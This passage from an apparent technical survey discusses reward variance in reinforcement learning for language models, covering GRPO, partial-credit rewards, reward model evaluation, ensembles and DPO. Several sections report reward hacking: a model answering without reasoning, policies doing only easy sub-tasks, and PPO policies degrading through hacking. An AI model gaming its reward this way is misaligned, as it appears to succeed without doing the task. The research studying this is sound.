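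Another response to the objection, used in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), is to keep dynamic sampling but enlarge the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts. This helps only if the correct responses came from sound reasoning. In one of the single-problem runs, the model earned its reward on a geometry problem by writing the correct answer with no reasoning. GRPO reinforced this behavior, and by step 58 the average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46 and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had dropped from 65.0 to 48.4 percent.

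The evidence so far suggests that dropping the hardest problems does little harm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares training on different parts of the MATH dataset, sorted by the results of eight attempts at each problem. The table gives average scores on five math benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
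| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Never solved in eight attempts | 31.9 | 35.5 |

Leaving out the unsolved problems changed the score by less than 1 point, too little to count as a benefit. Training only on them brought almost no gain for the smaller model and a slight loss for the larger one. These benchmarks mostly test the kinds of problems the models can already sometimes solve, so the results are weak evidence about how to train a model to solve problems beyond its current reach.

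### Sampling many responses and training on a few

PODS samples $n$ responses to a prompt but trains the policy on only the subset of $m$ whose rewards have the greatest variance. This subset is easy to find by sorting the responses by reward, because it always consists of some from the bottom of the list and some from the top. With 0/1 rewards, half of the subset is correct and half is wrong if there are enough of both. If one of 16 responses is correct and $m = 4$, the subset contains the correct response and three wrong ones, and the variance rises from 0.06 to 0.19.

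If every response in a group has the same score, so does any subset that PODS picks. PODS can still help indirectly by making larger groups practical when updates take more computation than generation. In the tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues, updates took three to five times as much computation as generation. If the ratio is four, generating 64 responses and training on eight takes about 2.4 times as much computation per prompt as generating and training on eight. At a success rate of 5 percent, it produces 2.9 times as many groups with mixed scores. In math training, where long responses make generation take more computation than updates, the same change would not be worthwhile.

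Liu and colleagues combined this rule with skipping solved prompts. Training then reached the same accuracy 1.7 times as fast in the single-turn setting and 2.6 times as fast in the multi-turn setting. They did not report how much each rule contributed.

### Signals that don't come from reward differences

Some methods keep the uniform groups and give their responses a nonzero advantage. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts prompts into clusters by meaning and keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards for each cluster. The baseline for a prompt mixes its own group's average with its cluster's average, with more weight on the cluster when the historical estimate is more certain. If all the responses in a group fail but similar prompts usually succeed, every response gets a negative advantage.

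When every response gets the same score, a historical baseline gives them all the same advantage. This produces no update on average, just as subtracting a constant from every score leaves the gradient unchanged. If the policy almost never solves the prompt, the negative advantages only make the wrong responses that were sampled less likely. If it solves the prompt occasionally, the groups do carry information, but a historical baseline ignores the current responses, so it can change the noise in the updates but not the expected gradient.

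Chang and colleagues still report a large gain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 51.7 on six math benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for their own GRPO run, and it needs no extra responses. But it changes the baseline and the scale for every prompt, so the gain may not come from how it handles the uniform groups.

According to Yu and colleagues' summary, RL-ZVP uses the entropy at each token to construct nonzero advantages even when all the rewards are equal. It can therefore treat a difficult decision differently from a routine one, and it makes use of responses that the algorithm has already generated.

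Entropy shows where the policy is uncertain, but it doesn't show which choice is right. The entropy at a position depends only on the tokens before it. If a token's advantage also depends only on those earlier tokens, the resulting update averages to zero over the possible next tokens. So on a prompt that the policy never solves, such an advantage adds variety at best. It is more useful when groups are sometimes all correct and sometimes all wrong, because the sign of the advantage can then reflect the outcome.

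### When no response ever succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a task that their model never solved. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, and the response must give the path from the center to a named endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. They chose to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

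All four methods that they tried failed:

- Dr. GRPO compares five responses per prompt. All of them were wrong, so it had no gradient.
- VinePPO scores each step of the reasoning by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by sampling continuations. No continuation succeeded, so every estimate was zero.
- Rewarding Progress estimates the same quantity with a different policy, the prover. When the researchers substituted provers that solved about 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs, 50 to 60 percent of the steps received a nonzero advantage. The model still never solved the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.
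- Best-of-N-aware finetuning rewards the model for getting at least one of $N$ attempts right. It gave the failures such large negative weights that training became unstable. A stronger KL penalty early in training restored stability but not success.

All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three nodes, which the model initially solved about 20 percent of the time. When training with the strong provers failed, the advantages varied but did not lead the policy toward a correct path, perhaps because the provers' approach was too different from the policy's.

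Changing the training prompts worked after changes to the algorithm had failed. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs as well. The easier graphs produced groups with both correct and incorrect responses from the start, and what the model learned from them carried over to the hard graphs. One of the provers, trained only on the five-by-five graphs, solved about 65 percent of the ten-by-ten ones. At that success rate the reward variance is 0.23, close to the maximum.

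Easier prompts help only if they require the same skills as the hard ones. When the easier graphs had two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When their branches had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither strategy helped on the hard graphs, so the model solved only the easy half of the prompts and the average training reward stuck at about 0.5. A mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which difficulty is right.

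Prakash and Buvanesh used one small model and one artificial task, and they leave open whether the result extends to math or programming. The approach also requires easier prompts that the model can sometimes solve. If there are none, supervised fine-tuning is still the most direct way to make a correct response likely enough to sample.

### Restoring variance with partial credit

A finer score can separate responses that get the same result on a pass/fail check. The experience with VinePPO shows that when every response fails, this score must be based on something other than the chance of final success, because that chance is zero for all of them.

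Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use sub-questions with checkable answers. Before training, they break each problem into a chain of smaller questions leading to the final one. During training, the model first tries the original problem eight times. If fewer than half of the attempts succeed, it gets the version with sub-questions and answers them all in one response. With $m$ sub-questions, the reward is

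$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{m} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{everything correct}]$$

where $k$ is the number of sub-questions answered correctly before the first mistake, and the last term is 1 only if all the sub-answers and the final answer are right.

Suppose there are four sub-questions and all eight responses get the final answer wrong. Three fail at the first sub-question, three answer only the first correctly, and two answer only the first two correctly. Their rewards are 0, 0.125 and 0.25, respectively. The variance is about 0.01 instead of zero, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best two responses each have an advantage of 1.4.

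With Qwen3-8B-Instruct, this stage raised average accuracy from 55.8 percent under ordinary GRPO to 65.9 percent on one set of training problems, and from 53.6 to 62.4 percent on another. Some of the gain may come from the sub-questions showing the model how to break a problem down, rather than from restored variance. The method requires breaking every problem into sub-questions offline and generating a second round of responses for the difficult ones.

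Partial credit also gives the policy new ways to earn reward without solving the problem. In the example, the two responses with an advantage of 1.4 are both wrong. A policy may learn to do only the easy part of a task, as happened in some of Shang and colleagues' runs with two constraints. If each sub-answer earned credit separately, the policy could also earn points by guessing the later ones. Counting only the answers before the first mistake prevents this, but then a response that reaches the correct final answer after a wrong sub-answer unfairly loses at least half of the available reward.

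Scoring style is even riskier, because a wrong answer can earn points for being short or fluent. The method's second stage therefore rewards useful, well-organized reasoning only in responses whose final answer is correct. A group with no correct response then has no reward variance again, so this stage comes only after the sub-questions have raised the success rate.

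## Training and evaluating reward models with variance in mind

A developer who wants to replace or retrain the reward model, rather than change the prompts or the algorithm, needs a test that predicts how good a policy the new one will produce. Benchmark accuracy predicts results well when a method uses the reward model's scores only to rank responses, as Best-of-N does, but much less well when a policy trains on the scores.

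### What the 2024 studies found

Several influential studies from 2024, using models that are now old, compared reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the policies trained on them. According to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that reward models with different benchmark accuracies did about equally well in PPO. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined whether accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites both among studies that attribute the weak link between benchmark accuracy and policy quality to flaws in the reward models, such as poor generalization. It adds that benchmarks can miss poor calibration.

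In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a small language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness and saved each one at many points in training, with accuracies ranging from 44 to 77 percent. They attributed the result to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

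For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy also gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one. For factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one, although the paper's discussion describes them as more varied. These figures describe rewards over a whole training run, not within each prompt, so they are weak evidence about reward variance. The evaluation was also weak, because the reward models used to score the final policies had accuracies of 70 to 78 percent, hardly better than the best reward models being tested.

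Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that accuracy did predict results. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different popular reward model, and collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the copies' responses without knowing which copy wrote them. Of the measures tested, accuracy on human preferences best predicted the users' ranking, with a correlation of up to about 0.8. A reward model's score in its weakest category was a better predictor than its average score. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the results.

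With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers used the same nine models to choose the best of many measures. The policies also scored close together, from 1172 to 1216, so users would prefer the best to the worst in about 56 percent of direct comparisons. The untrained model scored 1178, slightly higher than four of the trained ones. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

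The training method also prevented reward variance from affecting the results. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring of 16 responses as the preferred one and a response at a randomly chosen rank as the rejected one. Two reward models that rank the responses identically therefore produce identical training data, even if their scores differ in variance.

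### Good predictions for Best-of-N, poor ones for PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25 percent. For the Best-of-N test, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and had each of 113 reward models pick one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average Best-of-N result on seven sets of tasks.

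They then used PPO to train the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. These policies roughly matched a version trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training.

For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint over several training settings. This is a fair way to compare final quality, but it doesn't show how fast each policy improved. The theory of reward variance mainly predicts speed, so these results neither confirm nor contradict it.

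Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, or had trained on a different set of prompts. Changing the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap caused by the different starting model. Other benchmarks also predicted Best-of-N performance well and PPO performance poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a top reward model's recipe rather than use the finished reward model. On-policy accuracy and reward variance both depend on the policy as well as the reward model, so a low value of either one could explain the drop in PPO performance.

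### Newer tests

Later tests mostly confirm that a reward model's benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict how well it trains a policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly taught the policy to write longer responses. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce policies with higher ArenaHard scores, and *Nemotron-Cascade* argues that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more.

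*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose a response. The accuracy of their choices only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policy. A score that also checks the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on the HelpSteer3 dataset. A reward model that picks the right response for the wrong reason may fail on the new responses that the policy produces during training.

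Even a purpose-built benchmark can predict PPO results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. Its rank correlation with PPO results was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. These values suggest that the comparison covered only six reward models, in which case a random ranking would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy also usually predicted better than standard accuracy, but still weakly.

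### Testing a reward model on the policy's own responses

The theory suggests a test that uses the policy and prompts of the planned training run:

1. Draw 500 training prompts and sample 10 responses to each from the policy, with the same temperature and length limit as in training.
2. Score all 5,000 responses with each candidate reward model, and standardize each candidate's scores over the whole set.
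3. Compute the variance of the scores for each prompt. Report the average and the share of prompts with almost no variance, for instance those whose standard deviation is below a tenth of the median.
4. Have a trusted scorer, such as people or a much stronger model, judge the same responses or a sample of them. Report how often the candidate ranks pairs in the same order.

The average reward variance can be high even if many prompts give no gradient, so the share of prompts with variance near zero needs to be reported separately. Ten responses give only a rough estimate of a single prompt's variance, with a typical error of about 47 percent if the scores are roughly normal. Averaging the estimates over 500 prompts reduces this error to about 2 percent. With one judged pair for each of the 500 prompts, an accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

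Judging reward models by variance alone would favor noisy ones. A reward model that returned random numbers would have an average normalized variance of about 1, the highest possible value, because almost all of its variance would be among responses to the same prompt.

If the trusted scorer gives numbers, the covariance between its scores and the candidate's scores on the same prompt can reflect both variance and agreement. This covariance is the average product of the two sets of advantages, which equals the correlation times both standard deviations. The table shows these measures for reward models P, Q and R from the five-response example, with the original scores.

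| Reward model | Standard deviation | On-policy accuracy | Covariance with ground truth | Correlation with ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.018 | 100% | 0.0075 | 0.98 |
| Q | 0.34 | 26% | 0.086 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.40 | about 0% | −0.11 | −0.65 |

Covariance ranks Q first, P second and R last, the same order as their effects on the ground truth reward in the first plain gradient step. Correlation ranks P first, which matches the first step when rewards are standardized within large groups. A developer should therefore compare covariances for RLOO or Dr. GRPO and correlations for GRPO.

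Sampling takes little compute, because all the candidate reward models score the same 5,000 responses. A PPO run over 20,000 prompts needs at least 20,000 responses, plus the updates, for each reward model. Most of the effort goes into the trusted judgments, especially if people provide them. The test also applies only to the policy that produced the responses. A developer should repeat it during training, because variance can collapse and rare errors can become common.

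Existing preference pairs cannot replace on-policy responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, compared the scores of preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. HelpSteer3 had the largest average gap, but the reward model had difficulty consistently scoring responses to that dataset's prompts during training. The final run used prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF.

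### Margins and labels

The usual Bradley-Terry loss already affects how far apart scores lie. If people prefer one response to another with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A margin term asks for a wider gap by changing the loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

With a margin of $m = 1$, the reward gap that minimizes the loss grows from 1.10 to 1.78 for a 75 percent preference, and from 0.20 to 0.37 for a 55 percent preference. A constant margin should therefore raise reward variance, but much of the increase is a change of scale that normalization removes. A margin that depends on how strongly people prefer a response adds information, because it separates large improvements from small ones. These are predictions from the loss, not measured effects on policy training.

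The choice of labels has a similar effect. If three of five people prefer response A, the loss with a soft label of 0.6 is lowest at a score gap of 0.41. A majority label is equivalent to a certain preference for A, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Majority labels did produce larger gaps. The reward models performed about equally well in Best-of-N, but when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with PPO, the policy that used the majority-label reward model quickly got worse through reward hacking. The larger gaps may have sped up the hacking, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

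The benchmarks ranked these two reward models differently. On RewardBench, the majority-label model was more accurate, at 75.9 percent against 71.7. The soft-label model, which was the safer choice, led 59.3 to 57.1 on the human preference data that Frick and colleagues published.

### On-policy preference pairs

Bradley-Terry training changes the scores of the responses in its data, so training on pairs sampled from the policy should help the reward model separate the responses it will later score. The Pythia reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on different pairs fit this prediction.

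The drawback is that someone must label new pairs for each policy. As the policy changes, it may also start to produce responses unlike those in the reward model's data, which the reward model may score inaccurately. Mixing in some off-policy pairs, or collecting new pairs during training, should reduce this risk.

### Ensembles usually lower variance

An ensemble averages the scores that several reward models give the same response, which removes part of their individual errors. Suppose real differences between responses contribute a variance of 1, and each reward model adds independent errors with a variance of 1. A single model then has a reward variance of 2, half of which is noise. The average of five models has a variance of 1.2, a sixth of which is noise. Averaging is therefore likely to make the gradient smaller but more reliable.

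Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models doesn't remove errors that the models share. According to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, earlier experiments found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, especially when their scores are combined cautiously, but that their members can fail together. One cautious method is to take the lowest score, and another is to subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

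Hahami and colleagues derive both rules from one formula. If $\rho$ is the uncertain score of a response and $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient, the cautious score is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\rho/\lambda}\big]$$

where the average is over the ensemble. As $\lambda$ grows, this approaches the average score. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, it is exactly $\mu - s^2/(2\lambda)$.

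The paper recommends this normal approximation for small ensembles, but it can fail badly at common KL coefficients. Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. With a KL coefficient of $\lambda = 0.05$, the full formula gives −1.92, while the approximation gives about −27, far below any member's score. A few such responses would dominate the reward variance, and the policy would mostly learn to avoid responses on which the members disagree. The variance estimate is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71 percent for five members. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test the rule in training.

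### Reward models that predict their own uncertainty

A single reward model can also predict how uncertain each score is by returning a mean $r(x,y)$ and a standard deviation $s(x,y)$ for every response. The predicted variance $s^2$ measures the uncertainty in one response's score, while reward variance measures how much the mean scores differ across the policy's responses. If every response to a prompt has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the scores are very uncertain, but the reward variance is zero and so is the gradient. If the means range from 0 to 5 and every standard deviation is 0.1, the reward variance is high and the uncertainty is low.

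Training on the means ignores the predicted uncertainty. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty changes reward variance only if the uncertainty differs between responses. A moderate penalty lowers the variance if it falls mainly on the highest-scoring responses, which may be the ones the reward model overrates.

Learning both numbers from comparisons alone isn't possible, as Fang and colleagues show. In their model, people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

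$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score gap of 1 with standard deviations of 0.5 implies a 92 percent preference, and so does a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 5. The comparisons leave the scale undetermined, and with it the reward variance.

Their solution adds two labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 97.7 and 50 percent respectively, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges.

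PPO training stayed stable with the reward models that had threshold labels, while the policy trained on the same kind of reward model without those labels quickly got worse. In Best-of-N, ranking responses by a cautious score that subtracts a multiple of $s$ gave better results than ranking them by the mean. But the extra labels also carry a stronger model's judgments, and the best version's accuracy on RewardBench rose to 82.1 percent, about 10 points above ordinary Bradley-Terry training with soft labels. Better data may therefore explain part of the gain.

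### Preference variance in DPO

DPO skips both the separate reward model and the sampling of new responses during training. It treats $\hat r(x,y) = \lambda \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the policy's own implied score and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a counterpart of reward variance for this method:

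$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

Preference variance is zero when every pair is a toss-up and at most 1/4. For small score differences, it is about one eighth of the variance of the scores. Their bound on the DPO gradient for one prompt is

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\| \le 8\,\lambda\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

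with $L$ and $\gamma$ as in the policy gradient bounds. The exponent of 1/3 on the variance is the same as the 2/3 on the standard deviation in the theorem from 2023, and the proof uses the same split with Chebyshev's inequality.

The bound can't hold as written at the start of ordinary DPO training. At that point the policy equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every implied score is zero, and so is the preference variance. But the gradient for a pair is $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$, where $g$ is again the gradient of the response's log-probability. This gradient is generally nonzero, which is why DPO can start learning.

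A bound that works at the start uses the labels' preferences instead of the policy's. Suppose the labels favor $y$ over $y'$ with probability $p^*$, and both responses come from the policy. The expected gradient is then $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^* - \tfrac12)(g(y) - g(y'))\big]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its norm is at most

$$\lambda\,\sqrt{2L}\;\gamma\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[p^*]}$$

This supports Guo and colleagues' practice of estimating preference variance with an external reward model on responses from the starting policy. They sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

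| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The highest half always did best, beating a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. More reliable labels may explain the gain, since a reward model is more often right when its scores are far apart. Larger gradients probably don't explain it. Each pair used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and the first gradient for such a pair doesn't depend on the score gap, so prompts with tiny gaps count as much as the rest.

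Selecting prompts by preference variance also worked better than a simpler rule that selects them by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A single outlier can produce a large gap. If four responses score 10 and one scores 0, the preference variance is 0.10. If the five scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 10, the gap is the same but the preference variance is 0.22. Across two datasets and three sizes of reward model, the advantage over the gap rule was 0.4 to 2.1 points in adjusted win rate. The advantage was largest with the middle-sized reward model, although Guo and colleagues claim that it widens with the weakest one.

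Their most striking result uses UltraFeedback's original labels. Training on the 10 percent of prompts with the highest preference variance gave an unadjusted win rate of 37.0 percent, compared with a peak of 36.5 percent for the full dataset. The adjusted win rates were 34.3 and 32.5 percent. The experiment did not include a random 10 percent for comparison, so part of the gain may come from training on less data. Even so, matching the full dataset with a tenth of the labels would greatly reduce the annotation needed, because selecting prompts takes only five sampled responses per prompt and a reward model to score them.
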